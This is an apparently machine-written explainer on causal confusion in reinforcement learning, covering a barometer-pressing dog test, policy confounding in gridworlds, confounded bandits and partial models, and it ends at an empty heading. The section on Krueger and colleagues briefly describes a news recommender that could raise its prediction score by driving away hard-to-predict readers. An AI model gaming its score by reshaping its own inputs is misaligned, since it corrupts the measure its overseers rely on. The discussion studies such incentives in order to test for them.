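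In *Using Eligibility Traces to Find the Best Memoryless Policy*, Loch and Singh (1998) tested an on-policy algorithm called Sarsa(λ) on four problems with hidden states. Sarsa(λ) keeps a fading record of recent observations and actions, called an eligibility trace, and uses it to pass each new reward back to several earlier steps. It found the best memoryless policy, or a very good one, on all four problems. In one small maze, they confirmed this by evaluating all 4,096 possible policies.

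In *The effect of eligibility traces on finding optimal memoryless policies*, Loch (1998) then shortened the traces to see how long they needed to be. This experiment comes closest to separating Ashton's explanation from the rival explanation, because every version was on-policy and none used a replay buffer. With one-step updates, the algorithm failed on three of the four problems. In a simulated office, for example, it reached the goal in 51% of trials. Also updating one earlier step raised this to 77%, and two-step traces found the best known memoryless policy in all four problems. Longer traces weren't always better, since cutting them off abruptly after four or eight steps gave worse policies in one maze.

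Loch's results show that on-policy learning is not enough to protect an algorithm from hidden states, but looking two steps ahead can be enough. The dog also needs two steps to connect a press with the walk that follows it. However, none of Loch's problems had a button that could fake a reading, so they don't show what DQN would do with one.

*Mitigating Partial Observability in Sequential Decision Processes via the Lambda Discrepancy* (Allen, Kirtland and colleagues, 2024) uses the gap between one-step and Monte Carlo estimates to test for missing information. It proves that the two estimates agree in every Markov decision process and almost always disagree in a broad class of partially observable problems. In the dog's case, on random data, the one-step value of pressing and then leaving without a coat is 1.92, while the average return is −1. A user who computed both numbers would know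 that something was wrong with the observations before letting the dog act on the one-step values.

### The loss function may have tipped the balance

The simple model assumes that each Q-value settles at the average of its targets, which is true if training minimises the squared error. But the library's DQN uses the Huber loss, which is meant to keep rare outliers from disrupting training. This loss is quadratic for errors smaller than 1 and linear for larger ones, so a walk that turns out 15 points worse than predicted lowers the estimate no more than one that turns out 1 point worse.

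The dog's rewards are nothing like rare outliers. A coatless walk always earns either 8 or −8, so the average is far from both outcomes. Let p be the share of these walks that are sunny. If q is an estimate between 7 and 8, the sunny walks pull it up with strength p(8 − q) and the rainy ones pull it down with strength 1 − p. They balance at

q = 8 − (1 − p)/p

With f = 0.4, 69% of coatless walks on a high reading are sunny. The estimate q is about 7.6, while the true average is 3.07. The Huber loss moves the estimate close to the most common outcome, and the other outcomes have little effect on it.

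With the library's discount factor, pressing on a low reading is then worth −1 + 0.99 × 7.6, or about 6.5, and the same calculation gives 3.8 for the coat. The two are no longer nearly tied, and pressing is worth more for any f below 1, because q stays above 7 as long as sunny walks outnumber rainy ones. This would explain why all ten dogs pressed.

It also fits the persistent version better. On random data, pressing the button after a low reading has a value of about 6.2 in that version, compared with less than 4 for the coat. The outcome looks sensitive to small changes in the data for only one observation, a high reading with rain in the window. Coatless walks after that observation are sunny 54% of the time, and if that share fell below half, the Huber value of leaving without a coat would drop from about 7 to about −7. The ten dogs disagreed only on this observation, with eight leaving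 without their coats and two pressing again.

I would not treat this as settled, a careful reader might object, and the theory gives grounds for caution.

*Robust Losses for Learning Value Functions* (Patterson, Liao and White, 2022) points out that DQN's version of the Huber loss, combined with a moving target, doesn't minimise any known quantity. Where DQN's estimates settle is an open question. The calculation above assumes that the data and targets are fixed, but both change during real training.

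Other experiments suggest that the choice of loss matters. *Revisiting Rainbow* (2020) compared the two losses and found that DQN did much better with squared error in all the small environments it considered. A2C's critic already uses squared error in Stable-Baselines3, so the loss is another difference between Ashton's two algorithms. If this difference accounts for the ten out of ten, part of the result comes from a numerical safeguard unrelated to causation.

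### Is the test a straw man?

An obvious objection is that Ashton set DQN up to fail. DQN is designed for problems where the agent can observe everything relevant, but Ashton hid the pressure and the dog's last action from it. Methods for problems with hidden variables already existed, as Ashton acknowledges, but the paper doesn't use them.

Ashton replies that real applications almost certainly have hidden variables, and that every model of a real problem is wrong to some extent. Users need to know when this matters and why.

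The reply is convincing but limited, and A2C's results strengthen it. A2C found the best policy with the same incomplete observations, so the missing information made the problem harder for DQN but not unsolvable.

However, the objection does limit what we can conclude about causal reasoning. Singh and colleagues' example shows that one-step learning can fail in the same way when there is no predictor to manipulate. A2C stopped pressing the button after receiving poor returns, which it could do without understanding the barometer. Ashton calls its performance promising but leaves open whether it is an artefact of this environment, and in other environments on-policy learning fails instead.

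### Fixes, and experiments that would separate the explanations

The most direct fix is to add the dog's last action to its observation, as described above. Adding past barometer readings alone would not give the dog the same information, because a low reading followed by a high one could mean either that the pressure rose or that the dog pressed the button.

Ashton suggests trying a recurrent network, which carries a summary of the past from one step to the next. The network would have the same difficulty unless it also received the dog's actions as input, because a dog that sometimes acts at random can't tell from the readings alone what it just did. Allen and colleagues trained recurrent agents to reduce the gap between two value estimates that look different distances ahead. On larger problems, these agents often did significantly better than ordinary recurrent agents and never did worse.

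Either form of memory should help whichever explanation is right, so neither can tell us why DQN failed. Other changes can:

| Experiment | If replay and off-policy learning are responsible | If shared values and one-step targets are responsible |
|---|---|---|
| DQN with returns over two or more steps | Still presses | Stops pressing |
| A2C with one-step returns | Learns to wait | Does not settle on waiting |
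| DQN with squared error | Still presses | Some runs press, others take the coat |
| Last action added to the observation | Learns to wait | Learns to wait |

A2C with one-step returns is probably the most informative experiment, because it changes a single setting and keeps the learning on-policy. The multi-step DQN experiment would be slightly harder to interpret, because its returns would reflect whatever the dog did next at the time, including random actions from early in training. The dog might therefore stop pressing the button without learning to wait.

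It would be best to run all the DQN experiments with squared error as well as the Huber loss. After a press, sun and rain are equally likely, so the average Huber loss is the same for every estimate of the walk's value between −7 and 7. Even a dog that knew it had just pressed the button could therefore end up with almost any estimate in that range.

These experiments need few resources, but nobody appears to have published them or a replication of Ashton's original results. The results may depend on the library's version. The current Stable-Baselines3 source code for DQN has an option for multi-step returns, which makes the first experiment easy. But by default it now starts learning after 100 steps, whereas version 2.2.1 still waited for 50,000. A dog trained with today's defaults would begin learning from much less early experience, so its value of f could differ from that of Ashton's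 dogs.

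## Can an agent that runs its own experiments still mistake correlation for cause?

A DQN dog that presses a barometer button seems to have mistaken correlation for cause, yet there is a good argument that a reinforcement learning agent can't make this mistake. Causal inference is hardest for people who can only observe. A researcher studying medical records has to work out why each patient received a particular treatment, while a researcher running a trial knows why because they assigned the treatments. A reinforcement learning agent is like the second researcher, because it chooses an action, sees what follows, and can repeat this millions of times.

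### The argument that online learning is causal

Schulte and Poupart make the argument for online learning, in which an agent learns from its own interaction with the environment. In offline learning, it learns from a fixed record, usually of somebody else's behaviour. They distinguish the behavioural policy, which produces the data, from the policy that the agent learns from those data. The argument has four steps:

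1. An online learner produces its own data, so the behavioural policy and the learned policy use the same observations. A replay buffer makes no difference, because the older versions of the agent that filled it had the same observations too.
2. An agent is "transparent to itself". Whatever led it to choose an action is among the things it observed or the beliefs it formed from them.
3. Rewards come after actions and can't cause them. An action and a later reward can therefore correlate without causation only if they share a common cause.
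4. If the agent knows all the causes of its action and holds them fixed, no common cause can vary. The correlation that remains is the action's effect.

The last step is a short piece of algebra. As in the barometer example, an intervention removes one factor from the joint probability, in this case P(a | causes of a). But when those causes are fixed, this factor is the same number in every term, so it cancels out of the conditional probability anyway. If o stands for everything the agent has observed and remembers, then

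P(reward | o, a) = P(reward | o, do(a))

An agent that simply counts how often each action paid off has estimated a causal effect without needing any theory of causation.

Schulte and Poupart illustrate the exception with a hockey or soccer player. The player is healthy half the time, close to the goal half the time, and faces a healthy goalkeeper half the time. The player shoots only when healthy and close, and scores only if the goalkeeper is unhealthy. A coach who can't see the player's health notices that half of all close-range shots go in. If the coach then orders every close player to shoot, only a quarter go in, because half of the players shooting are now injured. A player who knows their own health doesn't make this mistake, because a healthy player near the goal has a one-half chance of scoring whether they chose the shot or were ordered to take it.

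Crossing online and offline learning with full and partial observability gives four cases:

| | Learner sees everything relevant | Something relevant is hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Online | Estimated effects are causal | Estimated effects are causal, given what the agent has observed |
| Offline | Estimated effects are causal, as with records of Go games, where the whole board is visible | Estimated effects may be wrong, as with the coach |

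The journal version of the paper, Schulte and Poupart's *When Should Reinforcement Learning Use Causal Reasoning?* (2025), gives a more exact criterion, which is whether the learner could carry out the behavioural policy itself. To do so, it must see everything that policy used. A coach can't carry out the policy "shoot if healthy" without knowing who is healthy. *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2025) agrees that a hidden confounder makes the two probabilities differ and that partial observability alone does not. Offline learning with hidden variables is the case that needs special methods, such as the DQN variant that Li, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025) propose in *Confounding Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning*.

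Schulte and Poupart make an exception for questions asked in hindsight, even in online learning. A player who has just missed a shot and wonders whether a pass would have worked better needs a causal model, because the miss is evidence about the goalkeeper.

### Where the premises can fail

The claim that an agent is transparent to itself is nearly true by construction for a program like DQN, whose action comes from its network and a random number generator. It is less likely to hold for people, who may act on tiredness or a mood they haven't noticed. Part of Bareinboim and colleagues' framework covers agents with biases of their own. They propose that such an agent consider the action it first intended, since that intention may carry information about whatever produced it.

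The replay buffer is a less obvious weak point. As long as the dog follows one fixed policy, no hidden common cause links its action to the outcome. A buffer that mixes several policies can create one, because the policy version affects both the dog's current action and its previous one. Suppose half of the high readings in a buffer come from a dog that acts at random and half from a dog that presses whenever the reading is low. In the random dog's data 40% of high readings are forced, compared with 50% in the pressing dog's data. On a high reading, the pressing dog always leaves without its coat and the random dog does so a quarter of the time, so most of the recorded walks come from the pressing dog. These walks have an average reward of 2.66, but the average would have been 2.82 if the dog had left without its coat at every high reading in the buffer.

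This error is small, and it disappears if the dog remembers its last action. Schulte and Poupart's equation assumes an agent that remembers its past observations and actions, which Ashton's dogs did not. Xu, Maasch and Gan point out in *Integrating Causal DAGs in Deep RL* that this situation is common. The guarantees of online reinforcement learning depend on the Markov property, which the raw variables in real applications often lack.

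The equation also has a limit that more memory wouldn't remove, because the action a appears inside do( ) but the observation o does not. The agent learns what its actions do in situations that arose in the usual way, and it may go wrong when something else has caused the situation. *Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2023) warns against assuming that on-policy learning is immune to spurious correlations, using a recommender system as an example. If the items that people click during training always have clickbait wording, the system may learn to recommend items for their wording. Its estimated click rates are correct for the items it has seen, but they may be wrong when the wording no longer goes with whatever people liked.

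### Too little exploration

The cancellation in the algebra requires P(a | causes of a) to be nonzero. An agent learns nothing about the effect of an action in a situation where it never takes that action, and even an agent that could run any experiment may have run very few.

Lyle, Zhang and colleagues (2021) showed in *Resolving Causal Confusion in Reinforcement Learning via Robust Exploration* that online agents can confuse spurious correlations with causes. They formalised the problem of identifying causal structure in a Markov decision process and found that the answer depends heavily on the policy that collects the data. When that policy explores too little, many algorithms fail, including some with PAC-MDP guarantees. A PAC ("probably approximately correct") guarantee here means that, with high probability, the algorithm acts almost optimally on all but a limited number of steps.

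An algorithm can be almost optimal and still be wrong about causes. Suppose that a door opens whenever a red lamp is lit, and that a blue lamp is lit at the same times in every room the agent visits. An agent that follows the red lamp and one that follows the blue lamp earn the same reward, so both can satisfy the same limit on lost reward. They would differ only in a room with one lamp lit, and an agent that is already doing well has no reason to look for such a room. *Resolving Causal Confusion in Reinforcement Learning via Robust Exploration* reports that this confusion can lead to catastrophic failure after even a mild change in the environment.

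To reduce causal confusion, Lyle and colleagues propose an exploration strategy that tests causal hypotheses by acting on the environment. It avoided such confusion better than the existing methods they compared it with, across a range of tasks.

*Resolving Spurious Correlations in Causal Models of Environments via Interventions* (Volodin, Wichers and Nixon, 2020) describes one such experiment, with an agent on a small grid that contains food, keys, chests and a button that switches a lamp. The agent's health drops at every step, and only food restores it. Opening a chest gives a reward and uses up a key. A separate program builds a causal model from observations of the agent. It predicts each variable from the variables one step earlier, using linear regression with a penalty that favours few connections.

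On two of the three maps, the agent usually has a key by the time it eats. The maps are noisy and sometimes show food where there is none. As a result, "food here and at least one key" predicts a rise in health better than "food here", and the program infers that keys improve health. To correct this, the agent has to lose its key by opening a chest and then eat.

Volodin and colleagues paid the agent to produce such data. They compared three reward schemes:

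- Under the "loss" scheme, the agent earns more when the causal model predicts badly.
- The "edge" scheme picks one supposed cause and effect and pays for a high value of the cause together with a low value of the effect, such as many keys and poor health.
- The "node" scheme pays for setting a chosen variable to a chosen value.

After each round, the program refits its model to the old and new data together. Agents that acted randomly and agents that sought the ordinary reward both found the true model on the map with randomly placed items, but almost never on the other two maps. Agents with the special rewards found it more often there, and the loss scheme did best on the fixed map because it didn't require guessing which connection to test.

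Given unlimited data, random behaviour would always be enough to tell cause from correlation if some causal model fitted the data perfectly. A random agent eventually tries every sequence of actions, so a model that makes no errors on its data makes no errors anywhere. Random behaviour can fail when the causal model's measurements are noisy. Volodin and colleagues compare the problem to predicting sunrise from a rooster's crow, which works well only within earshot, or from the sun's position, which works everywhere but is slightly noisy to measure. If it takes n correct moves in a row to get out of earshot, a random agent manages it about once in 2ⁿ attempts. The model with the smallest average error then uses the sun only if measurements of its position are wrong less often than that. With an error rate of 1%, that model uses the crow instead once n is above about six.

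The experiment's weakness here is that Volodin and colleagues scored the causal model rather than the agent's reward. An agent that wrongly connects keys with health can still eat when it is hungry. The mistake would lower its reward only if it planned with the model and went looking for keys when it needed food. The researchers also defined the variables by hand, so the program didn't have to discover what a key was.

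### When the agent's own habits create the correlation

In those examples, the misleading correlation came from the layout of the environment. *Bad Habits* (Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek, 2023) describes policy confounding, in which the agent creates the correlation by settling into a routine.

The main example is the Frozen T-Maze. The agent sees a green or purple signal, but only at the start. It then walks to the far end of the maze, where it receives a reward of 1 for reaching the goal of the same colour and −1 for reaching the other. Each step gives a reward of −0.1. The agent always sees its location and can remember past observations.

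While the agent is wandering, it has to remember the signal. Once it has learned to take the upper path after green and the lower path after purple, its location tells it which signal it saw, so it can forget the signal and still earn the maximum reward as long as nothing pushes it off its path.

Suau and colleagues define the phenomenon with the do-operator. Let Φ(s) be the part of the full state s, including its history, that the agent's network actually uses. A policy π confounds this representation if, for some situation and action,

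R^π(Φ(s), a) ≠ R^π(do(Φ(s)), a)

or if the same gap appears in the predictions of what the agent will encounter next. On the left is the reward the agent gets when its own policy brought it to this situation. On the right, something sets the variables in Φ(s) from outside, and the calculation covers every history compatible with them, including ones the policy would never produce. If the network uses only location, an agent that reaches the green goal under its own policy always earns 1. An agent that somebody places there earns 1 or −1, depending on a signal that its location no longer reveals. If both signals are equally likely, that averages 0.

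Suau and colleagues also prove that this happens whenever a policy lets the agent manage with fewer variables than the full task requires. The agent can also start to use a variable irrelevant to the task. In a maze where nothing is random, an agent that always takes the same route could ignore its location and rely on a step counter.

Ice added to the middle of the maze during evaluation tests whether the agent relies only on its location. The ice moves the agent from the upper path to the lower one, or vice versa, so an agent that does will head for the wrong goal. Any agent may fail when its environment changes, but the ice only forces the agent onto routes it could have taken in the original maze, and an agent that remembered the signal would still know where to go.

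Two other gridworlds test for the same habit:

| Environment | What the agent can come to ignore | Why it can ignore it during training | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen T-Maze | The colour of the signal | Each colour has its own path | Ice moves the agent to the other path |
| Key2Door | Whether it has collected the key | It always passes the key on its way to the door | The agent starts near the door without the key |
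| Diversion | Which row it is in | Its route never leaves the top row | A sign forces it into the bottom row |

Diversion is useful because the agent can see everything relevant at every step, so partial observability can't explain its failure. The network receives the row as input but learns not to use it.

Suau and colleagues trained DQN and PPO (proximal policy optimisation) on all three environments, with ten random seeds for each. PPO is an on-policy actor-critic method like A2C, but it limits how far each batch of data can change the policy. In each environment, PPO's return on the altered version rose at first and then fell as the agent committed to one route. DQN still performed optimally on both versions long after it had settled on a policy.

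They also swapped the colour of the signal in the PPO agents' memory at each location in the T-Maze and measured how much the agents' action probabilities changed. At the beginning of training, the swap had almost no effect. After 10,000 steps, it had a strong effect near the end of the upper path, where the agent has to choose a goal, which showed that the agents had learned the right rule. By 100,000 steps, they had lost that rule, and the signal affected their actions only at the start of the maze.

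DQN had an advantage because its replay buffer held 100,000 transitions, so it kept training on exploration by its earlier policies, which included cases where location and signal didn't match. When Suau and colleagues cut the buffer to 10,000 transitions, DQN's performance on the altered mazes deteriorated too. With the small buffer, it could still do well in the T-Maze if it continued to take a random action 10% of the time.

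Noise also helped PPO in the T-Maze. When a random action replaced the agent's choice 20% of the time, its performance on the ice no longer fell. Noise helped in Diversion too, but not in Key2Door.

This failure requires a network. An agent that kept a separate table entry for every full state could not drop the signal, because "upper path after green" and "upper path after purple" would be different entries. A table would not help the dog, because its observation leaves out the information from the start.

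*ReCCoVER* (2022) similarly checks trained agents before deployment, by placing them in alternative versions of small taxi and traffic environments where the correlations they may have learned no longer hold. If performance drops in some part of the environment, the method suggests which features the agent should use there instead.

### A default setting may explain part of PPO's failure

Suau (2025) returned to the three gridworlds in *Breaking Habits* and found that on-policy learning doesn't have to fail in them. The outcome depends on whether the policy learns from an action's value Q or from its advantage, which is Q minus the average value the critic assigns to the situation. PPO uses the advantage by default, as A2C does.

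Suau proves that, when a representation lumps several states together, the advantage of a state and action equals

(1 − P(s, a | Φ(s))) × (Q(s, a) − average Q of the alternatives)

The first factor is small for combinations that the policy produces often and close to 1 for rare ones. Common experiences therefore change the network less than rare ones do.

Key2Door shows the effect in numbers. In this version, the agent can see whether it has the key, moves only left or right, and earns 1 for reaching the door with the key and 0 without it. The table is for an agent that is next to the door and moves right, with a network that uses only location:

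| Chance of taking the best action | Chance it has the key there | Advantage with the key | Advantage without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 83.2% | 0.305 | −0.695 |
| 0.7 | 98.2% | 0.040 | −0.960 |
| 0.9 | 99.9% | 0.006 | −0.994 |

The Q-values stay at 1 with the key and 0 without it in every row. An agent that trains on Q-values keeps getting the full push to move right at this location. It almost always has the key when this happens, so it can learn to ignore the key. If the agent trains on advantages instead, that push shrinks to almost nothing as the policy improves.

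The table may also explain why noise didn't help in Key2Door. With two possible actions, replacing 20% of choices with random ones leaves a well-trained agent taking the best action 90% of the time. It would still have the key on 99.9% of its visits to the door, so it would hardly ever see a counterexample.

Over ten seeds, agents trained on advantages did well in both the original and altered versions of all three environments, while agents trained on Q-values did poorly in the altered ones. This held for both PPO and REINFORCE, a simpler method.

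The PPO agents in the 2023 experiments already used advantages and still failed. Suau hypothesises that this happened because most implementations of PPO normalise the advantages in each batch, which removes the difference in scale. When Suau switched normalisation on, PPO failed on the altered Key2Door again. This is good evidence that normalisation matters, though the two sets of experiments also differed in learning rate and some other settings. Larger batches helped the agents that trained on Q-values in Key2Door and Diversion but had little effect in the T-Maze.

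Subtracting the average doesn't change the expected policy update. It helps because training uses small samples, which often lack the rare cases. The proof assumes that the agent estimates Q at least partly from actual returns. The formula would no longer hold if a network that ignores the key also supplied the Q-values. Suau therefore claims only that advantages can reduce policy confounding, and draws no conclusions about more complex environments.

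### Why the verdict on the two kinds of algorithm reverses

The 2023 gridworld results reverse the verdict from the dog barometer:

| | Dog barometer | Frozen T-Maze |
|---|---|---|
| On-policy algorithm | A2C passes | PPO fails |
| DQN | Fails | Passes with a large buffer |
| Missing information | The dog never receives it | The agent receives it and stops using it |
| What counts as success | High reward under the training conditions | Correct behaviour off the usual path |

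The last row explains most of the difference. Once an agent settles into a routine, its observations become more reliable guides. Every high reading is genuine for a dog that never presses, and every visit to the upper path in the maze follows a green signal. This reliability helped A2C's score because Ashton tested the dogs with their routine intact, but it hurt PPO's because Suau and colleagues broke the routine before scoring.

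By their definition, A2C's successful dog is a case of policy confounding. It assigns a value of about 5.12 to leaving without its coat when the barometer reads high, which is correct as long as the dog controls the button. If a child in the house pressed the button, the same walk would be worth 0, but the dog would still leave without its coat. Its good score doesn't show that it understands the barometer any better than DQN's dog does.

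The reversal doesn't prove that old data are harmful in one test and helpful in the other, though. Suau and colleagues changed the size of the buffer and saw the result change, which is good evidence that old data matter in the T-Maze. Nobody has done the same for the dog test, where the replay buffer may have had little to do with DQN's failure. Ashton also used A2C as the on-policy algorithm, whereas Suau and colleagues used PPO.

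A modified barometer environment could test both questions on the same agents. The dog would see whether anyone had just pressed the button, and it would train in the usual way. During evaluation, someone else would sometimes press the button before the dog looked. If pressure at each step is independent of earlier pressure, a dog that still used the information about button presses would wait for a genuine reading and earn −1 + 4.12 = 3.12 on average from that point. A dog that had learned to ignore that information would go straight out and earn 0.

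## Which other causal mistakes have small tests been built to expose?

A replay buffer that mixes data from several policies can create a correlation that no single policy would produce. For the dog, this shifted one estimate by only 0.16. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) describes a test in which the same mechanism can reverse what the agent does. Four other small tests have the hidden variable in a different place, and in one of them a standard algorithm learns to avoid the mistake.

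### Playing against one's own last move

Krueger and colleagues studied learning systems that can change their own inputs. A news recommender scored on predicting clicks can raise its score by predicting better or by driving away readers who are hard to predict. One way to discourage the second is to train the system to maximize only its immediate reward, since changing the audience raises the score later. Krueger and colleagues wrote two tests of whether later rewards still influence a learner trained this way. They call them unit tests, after the small checks that programmers run on individual pieces of code.

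The reinforcement learning test is a version of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. Here the agent plays against its own previous action. It observes nothing, and its reward depends on its last two choices:

| Previous action | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defect | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperate | 0.5 | 0 |

Whatever the agent did last time, defecting raises its current reward by 0.5 and lowers the next one by 1. Always cooperating earns 0 per step, while always defecting earns −0.5. But the discount factor is 0, so only the current reward counts and the agent should defect. It fails the test if it mostly cooperates.

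The previous action and the current action both affect the reward. Neither action causes the other, but the agent's policy is a common cause of both. An agent in a cooperative phase probably also cooperated on the previous step, so cooperating now tends to coincide with the better row of the table. The agent can therefore mistakenly credit the current action with a reward that the previous action caused.

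With a discount factor of 0, Q-learning only has to average the rewards that came with each action. Suppose that a share q of the data repeats the last action. Then:

Q(defect) = q × (−0.5) + (1 − q) × 0.5 = 0.5 − q

Q(cooperate) = q × 0 + (1 − q) × (−1) = q − 1

Cooperating therefore looks better whenever q is above 3/4. If the two actions repeat at different rates, cooperating looks better whenever the two rates add up to more than 3/2.

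No fixed policy can meet that condition. An agent that observes nothing and cooperates with a fixed probability p chooses independently each time, so a share p of its cooperations follow a cooperation and a share 1 − p of its defections follow a defection, which always add up to 1. The extra repetition has to come from pooling data across phases in which the policy differed. Krueger and colleagues' agent acted at random 10% of the time and otherwise took the action with the higher average, so it took that action 95% of the time overall. If its data came equally from cooperative and defecting phases, each action would repeat about 90% of the time, and cooperating would look better by 0.31.

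The agent kept cooperating 80–90% of the time in three of the first five runs. Ten runs failed in a larger set of 30 that included those five. Some runs still failed when Krueger and colleagues extended them from 3,000 steps to 50,000. In the failed runs, both Q-values stayed near −0.07. By the formulas above, that means 93% of cooperations and 57% of defections repeated the previous action. The two rates add up to 1.5, the sum at which the actions' Q-values are equal.

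This probably explains why the failure lasts. While the agent is cooperating, an occasional random defection earns 0.5 and makes defecting look better. Once the agent switches to defecting, most of its defections follow other defections and earn −0.5, so cooperating soon looks better again.

To produce this failure, Krueger and colleagues gave the agent one artificial memory of defecting and earning −0.5, and fixed the starting state so that its first cooperation would earn 0 instead of −1. Without this kind of initialisation, the agent always learned to defect. The experiment therefore shows that the mistake can sustain itself, but provides little evidence about how often it would arise.

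Krueger and colleagues also tested population-based training, which trains many learners in parallel and, after each interval of a few steps, replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. The individual learners used REINFORCE with a discount factor of 0, and on their own they almost never failed the test by cooperating. With population-based training they often did, especially when populations were large and intervals were short.

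Selection may favour cooperators because it compares learners over a longer period, in which cooperation earns more reward. Or it may pick up the same correlation as Q-learning, since a learner that is cooperating now probably cooperated last time and so has a good latest reward. Krueger and colleagues isolated each reason with a different algorithm. When they replaced the selection step with a second layer of REINFORCE that maximised total reward over the interval, the agents failed only if the interval was longer than one step. Q-learning has no second layer, so only the correlation can explain its failure. Population-based training failed even with one-step intervals, which suggests that the correlation contributed there too.

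The other unit test is a prediction task. The learner predicts two random numbers that both average 0, so the best prediction for each is 0. If it predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other will have no variance on the next step. A prediction just above 0.5 therefore adds about 0.25 to the current squared error but removes the other number's variance from the next step's error. Learners trained with ordinary gradient descent did not exploit this, but those trained with population-based training and large populations often did.

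Krueger and colleagues tried a remedy called context swapping, in which several learners rotate through the same number of copies of the environment, moving on after every step. Each learner's reward then depends on what a different learner did last, which removes the correlation between its policy and the previous action. With context swapping, every Q-learning run passed. Cooperation under population-based training also fell to nearly the level of the individual learners, although ten learners with one-step intervals still cooperated up to 20% of the time. The method needs nearly interchangeable copies of the environment, and it did not work in their simulation of news recommendation.

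A designer could easily miss this failure, because the confounded agent earns more in the long run than the one that passes. A designer could detect the dog's mistake from the score alone, because the mistake lowered it.

### When the impulse to act carries information

The argument that online learning is causal depends on the agent knowing what led it to choose an action. In *Bandits with Unobserved Confounders*, Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl (2015) constructed a case where the agent doesn't know this. Their problem is a bandit, a task in which the agent repeatedly chooses among a few options with unknown payouts, in this case slot machines.

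An imaginary casino has two of them. Gamblers are drunk half the time, and the machines' lights blink half the time. Together these determine which machine a gambler feels like playing, though the gamblers don't know it. The casino does know, and it sets the chance of winning accordingly. Bold type marks the machine that a gambler chooses on impulse:

| | Sober, no blinking | Sober, blinking | Drunk, no blinking | Drunk, blinking |
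|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine 1 | **10%** | 50% | 40% | **20%** |
| Machine 2 | 50% | **10%** | **20%** | 40% |

In the causal diagram, drunkenness and blinking affect both the gambler's choice and the payout, and the choice also affects the payout. Someone who watches ordinary gamblers sees both machines pay out 15% of the time. State inspectors, who must check that the machines pay out at least 30% of the time, assign players to machines at random. They find that both pay out exactly 30% of the time, so the casino passes.

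A gambler who always plays the machine they don't feel like playing wins 45% of the time, although both comparisons suggest that the choice of machine doesn't matter. Even a player who knew the hidden state could do no better, because the machine the gambler doesn't feel like playing is the better one in every column.

Bareinboim and colleagues ran several standard bandit algorithms on this problem, and none chose the better machine more often than a coin flip would. One was Thompson sampling, which chooses each option with a probability equal to its current estimated chance of being the best. Over 1,000 plays, it won an average of 150.47 fewer times than the best possible player, which almost exactly matches the 15-point gap between win rates of 30% and 45%.

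The algorithm correctly estimated that P(win | do(machine)) is 30% for both machines, but that figure averages over situations the agent could have told apart by noticing its own impulse.

The remedy is to interrupt the decision, record which machine the gambler was about to play, and learn the payouts separately for each impulse. Giving Thompson sampling the impulse as an extra input produced most of the gain, cutting the shortfall from 150.47 wins to 11.03. A causal version reduced it to 0.94 by also using records of ordinary gamblers and favouring whichever machine looked better so far. The records already showed what happens to people who follow their impulse, so the algorithm only had to learn what happens to people who go against it.

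In a second version of the casino, an observer would recommend machine 1 but an experimenter would recommend machine 2. Gamblers who follow their impulse win 40% of the time on machine 1 and 15% on machine 2, while randomly assigned players win 35% and 37.5%. Going against the impulse is again best, winning 45% of the time. Ordinary Thompson sampling fell short by an average of 83.56 wins, compared with 13.39 when it had the impulse as an input and 4.71 for the causal version.

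A program like DQN has no impulses of unknown origin, so we learn little from the casino about how it would behave alone. The test is more relevant to programs that advise or replace people. A doctor's first choice of drug may reflect something about the patient that nobody wrote down, and a program that overrides the doctor without recording that choice loses that information.

### Planning with an incomplete model

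Some agents plan with a learned model of their environment. Predicting every future camera image takes a lot of computation, so many agents use partial models, which predict only the reward that will follow a series of actions. *Causally Correct Partial Models for Reinforcement Learning* (Rezende, Danihelka and colleagues, 2020) showed that this shortcut can leave the model confounded even when the agent has full information about what determined its actions.

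In the FuzzyBear example, an agent visits a forest and meets a teddy bear or a grizzly bear with equal probability. The agent sees which bear it has met and can hug it or run away. Hugging the teddy earns 1, hugging the grizzly earns −0.5, and running away earns 0. The partial model predicts the reward for plans such as "visit the forest, then hug" without representing the bear.

The kind of bear affects both the agent's action and its reward, so it is a confounder for any model that leaves it out. If an agent has learned to hug teddies and run from grizzlies, nearly every hug in its data went well. The model therefore predicts a reward near 1 for visiting and hugging, but the true average for an agent that hugs every bear it meets is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−0.5) = 0.25.

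A second version, AvoidFuzzyBear, makes this error costly by letting the agent stay at home for a reward of 0.6. Even a perfect agent averages only 0.5 in the forest, so it should stay at home. Let c be the chance that the agent reacts correctly to the bear it meets. A share c of its hugs are then with teddies, and the model's forecast for visiting and hugging is 1.5c − 0.5:

| Chance of reacting correctly (c) | Forecast for "visit, then hug" | What the agent really earns in the forest |
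|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| 0.9 | 0.85 | 0.425 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

The forecast is right for an agent that acts at random, but it becomes less accurate as the agent improves. Once c passes about 0.73, the forecast exceeds 0.6 and the planner sends the agent into the forest. Rezende and colleagues worked out the models that would result from 500 randomly generated policies and found the same pattern. The partial model's predictions were more unrealistically optimistic when the policy was better.

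Replacing the forecast with the correct effect of the intervention, 0.25, would keep the agent at home but still undervalue the forest. That number applies to an agent that decides to hug before it sees the bear, whereas a real agent can look before deciding.

Rezende and colleagues' solution resembles the one for the casino. The agent records both the action it intended and the action it took, which sometimes differ because of random exploration. The model learns to predict the intention, then the reward for each action given that intention. An intention to hug is a sign of a teddy, so the model doesn't need to represent the bear. With c = 0.9, the agent intends to hug half the time, and hugging then earns 0.85. Otherwise it intends to run, and running earns 0. The model correctly forecasts 0.425 for the forest, and the planner stays at home.

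In one experiment, a policy was trained entirely inside each model, using data from an agent that reacted correctly 90% of the time. Across 50 runs, the policy from the ordinary partial model had a predicted reward above 0.6 but earned less than 0.6. The policy from the corrected model earned the full 0.6, and its predicted reward was accurate. A planner that searched three levels ahead also failed only with the ordinary partial model.

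An algorithm in the style of MuZero, a DeepMind program that plans with a learned partial model, did surprisingly well even without the correction. Rezende and colleagues explain that it estimates the value of the first action, going to the forest, from returns the agent actually received. The bear hasn't appeared yet, so it can't have influenced that choice. The confounding enters only at the next action. A2C had a similar advantage in the barometer test, where it learned the effect of pressing the button from actual returns.

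### Taking one's own action as evidence

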